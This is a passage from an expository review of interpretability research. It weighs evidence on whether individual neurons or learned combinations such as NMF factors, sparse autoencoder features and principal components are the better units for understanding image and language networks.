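where h stands for the rest of the network and gives the probability of each label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities from the approximation are from the original ones, and is zero if they are identical. The number λ sets how much this matters. In the example, a factor of (10, 1) with strengths of 0 and 1 would preserve both predictions exactly, but it would approximate the first photograph by (0, 0) and have a squared error of 100. A researcher has to choose a λ that balances the two aims.

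Bhusal and colleagues compared the three methods with 25 factors each. The table gives their results for the classifier ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes. A higher deletion score means accuracy falls faster as the most important factors are removed, and a higher insertion score means accuracy recovers faster as those factors are added to an empty representation.

| Method | Squared error | KL divergence | Deletion score | Insertion score |
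|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

ICE reproduces the activations best and the predictions worst, which supports the objection. The failures can be severe for particular labels. On photographs of trains that the original network always classified correctly, CRAFT's approximation led to the right label only 40% of the time, while FACE's always did. The probabilities can also change when the label doesn't. Bhusal and colleagues use a standard inequality to turn the KL divergence into a limit on how much the probabilities can change. An average divergence of 0.22 still allows up to about a third of the probability to move from one label to another.

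The methods can also give different explanations of the same classifier. CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept for "rabbit", while FACE ranked the fur first. For a classifier of hair colour, CRAFT highlighted grey hair, ICE the forehead and FACE facial features. Bhusal and colleagues think FACE's explanations are closer to what the network uses, even where they are less intuitive. They did not run a human study, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how the extra penalty affects people's understanding of the factors.

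The penalty doesn't resolve NMF's ambiguity either, because it depends only on the product SD. It is therefore the same for both pairs of factors in the earlier example, (2, 1, 1) with (1, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 0) with (0, 1, 3), even though deleting a factor has different effects in each. At a position with activations (2, 1, 1), deleting the first factor of the first pair leaves (0, 0, 0), while deleting the first factor of the second pair leaves (0, ⅓, 1). FACE gives a better reason to prefer one approximation of the layer over another, but not to prefer one way of dividing that approximation into factors.

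### Groups of neurons in language models

Shafran and colleagues ran the most thorough causal tests so far of directions from this family of methods. They applied semi-NMF to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They used only 200 sentences, which another language model had written to illustrate 20 concepts.

Shafran and colleagues limited each direction to 1% of the neurons in the two larger models, or about 143 of the 14,336 in a Llama MLP layer, and to 5% in GPT-2, which has fewer neurons. They applied this limit at every training step, so the remaining neurons could adjust to the loss of the others.

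The first test was whether each direction responds to a recognisable concept. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, described what the texts that most activated each direction had in common, then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. More than 75% of the directions responded more strongly to the sentences that fitted, including directions for the word "resonate" and for historical documents. The results were about as good as those of published sparse autoencoders, and better than those of small ones trained on the same 200 sentences. The test is fairly easy, because a direction can pass even if it also responds to other things.

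In the second test, steering, Shafran and colleagues gave a model the opening words "I think that" and added a direction to its activations while it continued the text. They generated eight continuations for each combination of seven strengths and both signs of the direction, 112 in total. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation's fluency and how clearly it expressed the concept, each separately from 0 to 2. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings for the best combination of strength and sign. This mean is low if either rating is low. On a sample of 50 ratings, people largely agreed with GPT-4o-mini (a rank correlation of 0.8).

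The semi-NMF directions beat the sparse autoencoders at every layer tested. Although semi-NMF is unsupervised, its directions also often matched or beat a supervised method, the difference of means, which Shafran and colleagues calculated from 72 sentences with each concept and 72 without.

The absolute scores were low. Even with the best steering strength and sign, semi-NMF in Llama averaged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in the best of the five layers tested, out of a maximum of 2. A typical direction therefore either steered the text weakly or made it less fluent.

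The labels also make the steering results harder to interpret. For later layers, Shafran and colleagues described each direction by the words whose scores it raises or lowers most, because descriptions based on the input work less well there. The steering test then checks whether the model produces text about what the direction directly promotes (writing, in the earlier distinction). It does not check whether the same label also describes what activates the direction (reading).

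The comparison with sparse autoencoders is hard to generalise. The published autoencoders have far more features, of which Shafran and colleagues sampled 100 at random. The small autoencoders had only 100 features each and trained badly on so little data, with either too many features active or many that never became active. Barez and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with Shafran and colleagues' paper, describe semi-NMF as competitive on small-scale evaluations but say that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

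Shafran and colleagues did not include single neurons among their baselines, which is the more important gap for the dispute over single filters. One of their results is indirectly relevant. When they kept 5% or 10% of the neurons instead of 1%, steering did not improve, and in most layers it got slightly worse. In the best layer, the score fell from 0.45 with 1% to 0.34 with 10%. The useful part of each direction therefore seems to lie in relatively few neurons, though still more than a hundred.

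They also tried three ways of choosing the starting values, and all gave similar average scores. The choice therefore seems to have little effect on the method's performance, but the three versions may still have found different directions, since different sets of directions can have equal averages.

### Seven weekdays and their shared neurons

Shafran and colleagues found that the directions for the seven days of the week all shared a core set of neurons. Each day also had neurons that the others lacked, and the two weekend days shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays.

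They then tested the two kinds of neurons in GPT-2 Large. Strengthening the shared core raised the next-word score of every day's name by 4.7 to 6.0. Strengthening the neurons exclusive to one day raised the score of that day's name by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of the other days' names in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions involved neighbouring days. Thursday's neurons also slightly raised the score of "Wednesday", and Saturday's raised the score of "Sunday".

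The result supports the case for combinations, because the network appears to build "Thursday" out of a general part and a specific part, neither of which would be a good Thursday detector alone. But the same facts could also fit a single-neuron reading, in which each core neuron means "day of the week" and each exclusive neuron means "Thursday, as opposed to other days". The experiment strengthened whole sets of neurons, so it doesn't show whether individual neurons have such clear roles. An "exclusive" neuron may also have other roles, since Shafran and colleagues compared Thursday only with the other weekdays.

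They factorised the directions themselves to check whether such hierarchies are common. A second round of semi-NMF combined narrow directions into broader ones, much as JavaScript and Python might combine into programming. In Llama, the 50 words that a broad direction promoted most included 46% of the top words for related narrower directions, compared with 5% for unrelated directions. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

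Shafran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the network and isn't an artefact of the method, but the random comparison doesn't quite establish that. The second factorisation approximates each narrow direction by a non-negative sum of broad ones, so the two are similar by construction, and we would expect them to promote some of the same words. A better control would build a hierarchy the same way from directions with no real hierarchical structure and measure the resulting overlap. The weekday experiment is less open to this objection because it tested the shared and exclusive neurons directly.

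### Why an effect on the output is not enough

Steering with a group of neurons can work even if the network never uses the group as a unit. Suppose one MLP neuron adds the vector u to the residual stream and another adds v, and later layers respond to u and v in unrelated ways. Steering along a direction that combines the two neurons equally adds u + v. If both vectors happen to make the model more likely to write about music, the combined direction will steer it towards music, and a researcher may label it "music" even though the grouping plays no part in how the network works.

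To test whether a factor's particular mixture of neurons matters, researchers could apply the same intervention to the factor, to its strongest single neuron, to random groups of the same size, and to a rival factorisation that fits the activations equally well. A clearer effect from the factor than from all the others would be evidence that the mixture matters. The experiments on CoinRun and on language models show that some factors capture part of what the network uses, and the work on photographs shows that factors can be good summaries. None of these studies made all three comparisons, so they don't establish whether the factors are the network's own units or a convenient way of dividing up its activity.

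## Which directions people can understand

None of the NMF studies asked people to compare a layer's single filters directly with its factors and say which made more sense. Other researchers have made similar comparisons, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they compared different things. Comparing single filters with random directions tests whether the axes are special, while comparing them with directions chosen by a method tests whether other directions are better. Single filters can do better than random directions and still do worse than chosen ones, as they do on most measures.

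### Looking at top images and counting concepts

Szegedy and colleagues were judging top images by eye when they found random directions as easy to interpret as single units.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. Their data set, Broden, has photographs labelled for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, in most cases for every pixel. For each filter, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the data set. They enlarge the filter's activation map to the size of the photograph and mark the region M where it exceeds this level. The filter's score for a concept is the intersection over union of M and the region labelled with that concept, with the intersection and the union each summed over the photographs. A filter counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if its score for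 that concept is above 0.04. The score of a layer is the number of different concepts its filters detect, so ten filters that detect dogs count once.

Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places. When they rotated the activation vectors at random, the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell further the more the axes turned. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the later journal version, reports that full rotation also reduced the count significantly in two more AlexNets, one trained on another collection of places and one on ImageNet. Rotation loses no information, so the drop can't be because the layer became worse at telling photographs apart.

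### How both results can be right

A few top images show much less of a direction's behaviour than the top 0.5% of positions do. Suppose one filter detects wheels and another detects grass, and a direction mixes them as (0.8, 0.6). We have 100 photographs of wheels, with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10 on the wheel filter, and 100 photographs of grass with the same activations on the grass filter. No photograph contains both. The best grass photograph scores 6 on the mixed direction, and about 25 wheel photographs score at least as high. The top nine images are therefore all wheels, and someone who looks only at those will conclude that this is a wheel direction, even though the top 100 contain about 57 photographs of wheels and 43 of grass.

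A random direction in AlexNet's last convolutional layer combines 256 filters instead of two, so we would expect the lower-ranked images to be even more mixed. But a filter with a large weight and a few very strong activations can still determine which images rank highest. People looking at those images would then see a theme, even though the direction matches no concept in Network Dissection.

The two methods also differ in what counts as a theme. A person can notice a property that is on nobody's list, but can also imagine one that isn't there. Network Dissection counts only matches to a fixed list of concepts. Its total is the number of different concepts matched, so if rotation left many directions that all responded to sky, they would add only one. Finding 80% fewer concepts therefore doesn't mean that 80% fewer directions were interpretable.

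Network Dissection still gives better evidence on whether the axes are special, because it applied the same rule to both sets of axes and covered far more of each direction's activity. Szegedy and colleagues found that top images alone are a poor way to tell a special direction from an ordinary one.

### What a match is worth

A score of 0.04 is a low threshold. If a filter's marked region and the labelled concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels, the score passes 0.04 once they overlap on about 7.7% of each region's area, so more than 90% of what a "lamp detector" marks could be something other than lamps. This overlap is still about 15 times what we would expect by chance, so a match is meaningful, but it doesn't show that the filter detects only lamps. The threshold can also be impossible to reach if a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, as a common colour might, because a region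 of 0.5% would then score below 0.04 even if it lay entirely inside the concept. Bau and colleagues say that changing the threshold changes how many filters pass but leaves the ranking of the networks stable.

They also had raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the labels. Raters saw 15 images with the most activating patches highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of them. For the filters in the last convolutional layer that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the list, which has few good words for the simple patterns that early filters detect.

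The same problem could affect the rotation result, since people checked only the original filters. The count leaves out any rotated directions that respond to properties people would recognise but Broden doesn't label. It would also be wrong about some single filters. The filter that Cammarata now describes as a V-shape detector would probably be labelled a cat detector or a car detector, or get no label.

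*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) argues that single concepts from a labelled data set may be too simple to describe a neuron, and uses logical combinations instead, such as "dog faces, cat bodies, and car windows". Combinations can describe an unusual filter more accurately, but they also make it easier to find a description that fits by chance. Network Dissection tests 1,197 concepts, which can form about 285 million combinations of the form "A or B or C". If a search through all of them finds a decent match for a filter, we need to know how good a match the same search would find for a random direction.

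The 0.5% threshold is a choice, and *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) warns that setting it so high gives only a partial view of what a neuron recognises. Such a high threshold can also make a space look uninterpretable when it is interpretable at lower activations, or the reverse. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* similarly criticises methods that explain only a neuron's highest activations. The inputs that produce lower activations are often quite different and can't be reliably predicted from the top ones. In the example with wheels and grass, someone who had seen only the top 25 images would have no reason to expect the grass.

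Finally, a neuron that is easy to describe is not always a sign of good performance. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* found that such neurons were associated with accurate predictions in image classification, but with worse predictions in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, where they often reflected shallow shortcuts.

### Random directions are a weak opponent

Even if we accept the rotation result, it doesn't show that the filter axes are the best directions for a person to study. Suppose a layer with 256 filters has 10,000 perfectly clear features, all of them off the axes. If we rotate the axes at random, the chance that any of the 256 new axes comes within 60 degrees of any of these features is less than one in a billion, because almost any two directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A random rotation would therefore find almost none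 of the features, and single filters could look better than the rotated axes just by being slightly clearer than noise.

Bau and colleagues write that a concept will often align with a combination of several units, and describe their aim as measuring how well single units match single concepts. To find out whether combinations match concepts better, researchers have to choose the combinations carefully.

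In *Net2Vec* (2018), Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi started from a concept, rather than starting from a filter and looking for the concept that fits it best. Using Broden's labels, they trained a weight for every filter so that the weighted sum would pick out the concept. They found that most concepts needed several filters, and that one filter often helped to represent several concepts.

This result is compatible with the rotation test, even though it gives the opposite impression, because many filters can match some concept fairly well while most concepts still match a combination better. A single filter is a combination in which all the other weights are zero, so the best combination can't do worse than the best filter on the training photographs. The comparison is therefore informative only on new photographs. A better match there shows that the information about a concept is spread over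 several filters, but not that the network uses the combination as a unit. The method also can't discover a feature that nobody has labelled, because the labels determine which directions it finds.

### Letting a computer judge the pictures

A method that finds directions without labels needs another way to measure how interpretable they are. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) defined a direction's interpretability index as the average similarity between pairs of the five images that most activate it. Their main measure of similarity was LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in another trained image network.

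To find directions, they averaged each filter's activations over all positions in an image, grouped the resulting vectors with k-means clustering, and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They tested this on an early layer with 256 filters in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The cluster directions scored higher than single filters and directions from PCA, NMF and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are statistically independent. Their mean score of −0.0159 (in arbitrary units) was also higher than the −0.0188 from a sparse autoencoder at its best setting. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made little difference.

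The index has some support from human data. In earlier experiments, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues asked people which of two images would strongly activate a unit. Klindt and colleagues used LPIPS to make the same choices. Its choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet (up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but not in the later ones. They therefore used only an early layer for their main tests. This was sensible, but it leaves out the layers where dogs' heads and cars appear, and where polysemantic filters cause the most problems. The human data also came from a different network, trained on much larger photographs.

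A more serious problem is that the index gives high scores for grouping similar images, which k-means does anyway. Suppose the first filter in a layer detects curves, the second brick and the third grass. A curve on brick gives (10, 9, 0) and a curve on grass gives (10, 0, 9). Both are top images for the curve filter, but they are far apart in activation space and look different overall, so the filter gets a low score. The top images for a direction through (10, 9, 0) are all curves on brick. They resemble each other, so this direction gets a higher score, although a person might find "curve" the simpler and more useful description.

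The results fit this suspicion. Klindt and colleagues found the same gap between filters and clusters in an untrained network, so learned features can't be the whole reason. They also found it in recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and in human brain scans, where each measured point already averages over many neurons. They suggest that all these systems may store features in combinations, but the same pattern would appear if the score simply favoured clusters. Training did change what the images that activated a direction had in common. Colour was the best predictor of which images activated a direction before training, and the image's label was the best predictor afterwards.

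Their test of pairs is less open to this objection because it involves no clustering. For every pair of filters in the layer, they standardised the two activations, added them, and compared the index of the sum with that of the better filter. Most sums did worse, but a good fraction did better, including some from pairs whose activations were uncorrelated. Filters that were already interpretable had the least to gain. Mixing filters therefore helps only in some cases, mostly where the single filters are unclear.

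Doumanoglou and colleagues measure interpretability with Network Dissection instead. Their method trains a set of detectors, each with a reading direction and a threshold, so that every patch of an image switches on only a few of them. It also favors detectors for which the network's prediction is uncertain on patches that fall near the threshold. They report that its directions often score substantially better on interpretability than those from PCA and NMF.

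This comparison also favours the new method. Network Dissection scores a detector on how well it marks the right region of an image, and the new method trains detectors to be either on or off in each patch. PCA and NMF are fitted only to reproduce the activations. Scoring NMF's factors by dot products also picks up activity from other factors that share their filters. The result supports the method as a way to find labelled concepts, but it doesn't show that the method beats single filters. Doumanoglou and colleagues call labelling by Network Dissection a best-effort approach, because the limits of the labels may lower the scores of directions found without them.

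### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of a real network's features, so it helps to test the methods on a layer whose features are known. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built an artificial layer of 28 edge filters. The filters differed in the frequency (fineness), angle and phase (which side of the edge was dark) of the pattern they preferred. From the layer's activations, ICA recovered all three properties, PCA recovered frequency and phase, and NMF recovered none.

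NMF may have failed because of how Dey and colleagues made the pictures. They took points along each direction and generated an image to match each point. With PCA and ICA, the points lie on a line through the average activation vector, so their vectors from the origin differ in direction. With NMF, if the other factors stay at zero, every point along a factor is a multiple of the same vector. They optimised the images to match only the direction of each point's vector, not its length, so the images for an NMF factor would all look much the same. This fits their report that the NMF pictures showed no meaningful variation. Dey and colleagues suggest instead that the non-negativity constraint could be responsible.

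The researchers then examined the first two layers of InceptionV1, where earlier work on single filters suggested seven properties to look for, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between green and purple. Using 16 components, they found all seven in both layers with ICA, but only five in the first layer and six in the second with PCA. They judged the results themselves, knowing what they hoped to see, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

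The artificial layer also shows that "single filters or combinations" can be the wrong way to put the choice, because a person may want both descriptions. Each of the 28 filters is easy to describe as a detector of edges of one fineness at one angle, with one particular side dark. But angle is a property of the whole family, and only a combination of filters can represent it.

### Asking people to spot the order

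The same group later ran a study with people to compare the principal components of AlexNet's layers with its neurons (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*). For each direction, participants saw two series of the same image patches, one ordered from low to high values along the direction and the other in random order. They had to choose the series that changed coherently from left to right.

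Dey and colleagues report that, on average, the 22 participants did better with principal components in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance in the activations, the same share as the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance.

This is a strong practical argument for anyone who doesn't have time to look at 2,782 neurons. It is weaker as evidence about the network, because no set of 42 neurons could have beaten PCA on this measure.

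Differences in variance may also explain part of the result with people. On average, each of those 42 components covers about 66 times as much variance as each of the 2,782 neurons. Moving along a high-variance direction changes a patch's activations a lot, so the pictures should change visibly. Moving along a single neuron may change the pictures so little that the ordered series looks almost as random as the shuffled one, even if the neuron responds to one clear property.

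The task also doesn't require a direction to stand for one thing. In the dog-and-car example, PCA returned a component that meant roughly "more dog than car". A series that runs from cars through mixed pictures to dogs has an obvious order, so participants would pass easily. They would have understood something true about the layer without finding a separate feature for dogs or cars.

### Asking people to recognise the pattern

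In the largest human comparison so far, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*) recruited 481 people for three online experiments to test groups of filters from NMF. In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activate a direction, nine contrasting images on the left, and two new images in the middle. The participant had to pick the new image that shares the pattern of the images on the right. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

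Half of the directions were single filters, 80 from each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. To choose a matching combination for each filter, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that most activate it, used the NMF method CRAFT to split the activations of the filter's layer into ten factors, and kept the factor that was most often the strongest across those images. Each participant saw only filters or only factors.

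| Experiment | Network | Correct with single filters | Correct with NMF factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Experiment II is the most informative because it addresses a flaw in the earlier design. If the images on the right are all fish and those on the left are all monkeys, participants can choose the new picture that isn't a monkey without knowing what the filter detects. For Experiment II, Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images from the same categories as the activating ones, or from related categories. The factors' advantage over filters grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. If we assume that participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it in about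 70% of trials with factors and 52% with filters in Experiment II. After looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues think the matching only partly solved the problem.

People recognised factors from deeper layers more easily than factors from early layers (a correlation of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16). Single filters showed no clear trend with depth. We would expect this if deep layers have more to represent and therefore mix more features on each filter.

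This result is better evidence than the automatic scores, because people did the judging and nobody fitted the factors to their answers. But the comparison still gives the factors two advantages.

For each filter, Colin and colleagues kept only the 2,500 images that activate it most and the 400 that activate it least, and ranked this same set along the factor. The images that illustrate a factor are therefore nearly always high on the factor and fairly high on the original filter, which should make them more alike than images chosen for the factor alone. Over the whole collection of photographs, the factor's top images might include some that don't activate the filter at all, and participants never saw those.

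A factor also has less to cover than a filter. If a filter responds to both cats and cars, its top images will contain both, and participants will be confused. When factors are fitted to the same images, one can cover the cats while another of the ten covers the cars. The experiment shows that the smaller group is clearer, but someone who replaced the filter with factors would have to look at several of them to learn as much about the filter. Colin and colleagues say that later work should test factors fitted to all of a layer's activations, instead of a separate set for each filter. A simpler alternative is also worth testing, such as sorting a filter's top images into groups by appearance and showing one group at a time. If people did equally well with those groups, the gain would come from splitting up the images and not from finding a better direction.

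Colin and colleagues also found that the choice of directions can change which network looks more interpretable. With single filters, participants did about equally well on ResNet50 and VGG16. With factors, they did better on ResNet50 (85.1%) than on VGG16 (81.5%). Ranking networks by their single filters may therefore measure how well each network's features line up with the axes.

They attribute the difference to superposition because ResNet50's factors are spread over more filters. They measure this spread on a scale from 0 (a factor that uses all filters equally) to 1 (a factor that is a single filter). The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, which in a layer of 512 filters is equivalent to an even spread over about 195 and 166 filters. But ten factors would be mixtures in either network, and the small difference in spread could reflect superposition or just more filters that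 fire together.

### Language models

The evidence against single neurons seems even clearer in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder. According to Colin and colleagues, one of the researchers rated 162 neurons and features, using examples across the whole range of activations, and found the features much more interpretable. Sampling the whole range avoids the problem with top images, but one person's ratings are a weak basis for a general conclusion, as the disagreement between the two raters in the CoinRun study suggests.

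*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Adly Templeton and colleagues, extended the comparison to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream in the middle of the model and compared the resulting features with the MLP neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so the autoencoder wasn't just finding the neurons again. Another language model also rated randomly chosen features as easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

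These results are hard to reconcile with Cammarata's estimate that most neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. But the models differ, and a neuron with one main function could still score badly in a test that includes its weaker activations.

Sparse autoencoders also have an advantage similar to that of k-means in Klindt and colleagues' work. Training a sparse autoencoder rewards directions that are active on few inputs, and a direction that is active only on a handful of very similar texts is easy to describe. Klindt and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues tested this on an untrained language model and still found directions that were more interpretable than the neurons. Some of the clarity that people see in a feature can therefore come from patterns in the text rather than from anything the model learned.

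## Whether separately trained networks share the same axes

A computer can check whether units in two separately trained networks respond to the same inputs, without needing a person, a list of labelled concepts or another model to judge what the units mean. If the axes were arbitrary, each training run would arrive at its own random set. Rotating one network's activations would then only replace one random set with another, and on average its units would match the other network's units as well as before. If rotation makes the match worse, the original axes can't be arbitrary.

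We would learn less from a mismatch than from a match, because two networks might each give every feature its own filter but learn different features. The axes would then matter in both networks even though their filters don't match. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) therefore separates the question of whether any other set of axes would work equally well in a network from what would make different training runs arrive at the same set.

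Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from image networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found a set that the networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on how closely it resembled human brain activity. But each of these dimensions can be a mixture of many units, so networks may share them without sharing single filters.

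### How the rotation test works

Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams, in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), called the two possibilities the "convergent basis hypothesis" and the "arbitrary basis hypothesis", and rotated the axes gradually to decide between them. de Varda and colleagues use a later version of the test, which has five steps:

1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record every unit's activations.
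2. For each unit in the target network, find the unit in the source network with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, on some of the inputs.
3. Keep these pairs, calculate their correlations on inputs that played no part in the matching, and average them over all target units.
4. Rotate the source network's activations gradually towards a random set of axes, repeating the matching and scoring at each stage.
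5. Use gradient descent to search for the rotation that gives the best match, and score it on held-out inputs too.

The third step is necessary because a source network has hundreds or thousands of units, and some of them will correlate with a target unit by chance.

Suppose two networks each have one unit for ears and one for wheels, and the two features vary independently and by the same amount. The score on the original axes is 1. If we rotate the first network's axes by 30 degrees, its ear unit becomes 0.87 × ear + 0.5 × wheel, and the score drops to 0.87. At 45 degrees it is 0.71. If the first network had instead learned axes 30 degrees from the second network's, the score would start at 0.87, and the search in the last step would raise it to 1.

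Random axes never score zero, because each target unit is matched with the best of many candidates. With 512 independent features of equal strength, the best of 512 random axes would typically have a correlation of about 0.14 with a given target unit. In real networks many units rise and fall together, so random axes can score higher than that. The evidence for shared axes is therefore how much higher the original axes score than the random ones. The best rotation shows how much better a different set of axes could do.

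### Image and audio networks, and the brain

*Soft Matching Distance* found that the axes of image networks matched better than chance across different architectures and training data. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to several brain systems and to convolutional networks for natural images and sounds. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

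De Varda and colleagues compare their results with that study and report that the original axes of convolutional networks and human perceptual cortex come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do. This supports single filters more strongly than Network Dissection's rotation result does, because the original axes also do fairly well against axes optimized to match the other network.

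Khosla and colleagues also report that the shared axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, and that they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The reduction in active neurons fits Whittington's argument that mixing independent factors uses more energy.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, raise the possibility that people's brains share axes for faces, places and food because these things matter biologically. Image networks have no biological needs, so biological importance can't directly explain why their axes match each other. It might still affect them indirectly, because people choose which photographs to take and how to label them.

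Networks may also share groups of axes without sharing every axis within a group. For example, two networks might both have five filters for floppy ears, but divide the range of droopiness and length differently among them. Mixing the ear filters with each other would then reduce the match between the networks only a little, while mixing them with wheel filters would reduce it a lot. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Imran Thobani and colleagues suggest a similar idea, comparing brains and networks with linear maps that can mix units only within certain subspaces. Nobody knows yet what those subspaces are, and Thobani and colleagues expect that finding them will take new methods.

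### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the test to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They ran 627 sentences through each model and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. They compared one model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a second copy of itself with a different random seed. They also matched all 12 models to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, by finding the best single coordinate for each voxel (a small block of brain tissue).

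| Target | Mean correlation, original axes | Mean correlation, random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain scans, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain scans, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

Rotating the axes lowered the match score between language models by an average of 0.021 before rounding. The drop is tiny, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs, and in all 12 models in both brain experiments. The two copies of Pythia-160M had the highest score of any pair, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the others, so the effect doesn't depend on the models having the same design. It also appeared in Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

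With a correlation of 0.27, the typical coordinate shares only about 7% of its variance with its best match in another model. Most of that similarity remains after a random rotation, so it can't come from the particular axes. It probably comes from broad patterns that affect many coordinates at once, such as the length or subject of a sentence.

Differences in scale could explain part of the remaining gap. Suppose one coordinate varies ten times as much as another. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both new axes mostly follow the large coordinate, and their correlation with the small one is only 0.10. In a bigger layer, rotation could therefore lower the score even if all the two models had in common was keeping one large coordinate separate from the rest. De Varda and colleagues found that the first token of a sentence, and sometimes the last, had activations orders of magnitude larger than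 the others, which inflated the results, so they left those tokens out. This removes the most extreme activations, but coordinates may still differ in scale on ordinary words.

The same test can use a property of language as the target. De Varda and colleagues looked for the coordinate that best tracked whether a made-up word had the right ending, whether a sentence was grammatical, or whether a phrase put something in the right category, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" versus "caterpillars, and other gems". They did the same for people's ratings of how strongly a word relates to each of the senses and of how pleasant or exciting it is. The original axes beat random ones on average for all five kinds, by 0.018 to 0.054, although for the emotional ratings this was true in only 9 of the 12 models.

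The best rotation did far better than the original axes on the language properties and when matching other models. The gap was smaller for the brain scans, but the best rotation still did better in every model on every target. For the language properties, one rotation fitted to all 16 tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each task. This is not very surprising, because the tasks involve 23 target values in total and a residual stream has hundreds of dimensions or more, which is more than enough to give each target its own axis.

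The search for the best rotation chooses axes to fit the target, so a high score shows that one model contains the information that another model has on single coordinates, but not that the rotated axes are the first model's own features. The original axes weren't fitted to the target, so it's unreasonable to expect them to score as high.

De Varda and colleagues also trained a linear readout for each language property and examined how its weights were spread over the coordinates. In every model, the readout relied on fewer coordinates with the original axes than with randomly rotated ones. This suggests that information about a property is somewhat concentrated, which could help a model keep properties from interfering with each other. But the model's own later layers may use different weights from the trained readouts.

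In Pythia models, the advantage over random axes grew fastest after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or about 60 billion tokens. It was still growing at the last step, so longer training might increase it further.

### Why hard tasks could lead to the same axes

The ReLU argument gives a reason for a network's axes to be special, but not for two networks to have the same axes. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It builds on an idea Yamins had developed informally with Rosa Cao, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them are more likely to resemble each other.

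The comparison uses the numbers that go into each layer's ReLUs. Two layers are weakly aligned if we can calculate one layer's numbers from the other's using the same matrix and constant for every input. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one layer is a rescaled copy of a unit in the other. For example, a layer and a rotated version of it are weakly aligned but usually not strongly aligned.

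Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, with a ReLU in between, then every unit the first network really uses must have a match in the second. Suppose the first network has units with inputs x and y, and the second has units with inputs x + y and x − y. These layers are weakly aligned. Now suppose a unit in the first network's next layer receives ReLU(x), which is flat when x is negative and rises when x is positive, so its graph bends at x = 0. The second network can only add up multiples of ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x − y), which bend where x + y = 0 or x − y = 0. No choice of weights moves those bends to x = 0, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned. Both layers can be weakly aligned only if the units bend in the same places, which means having the same axes.

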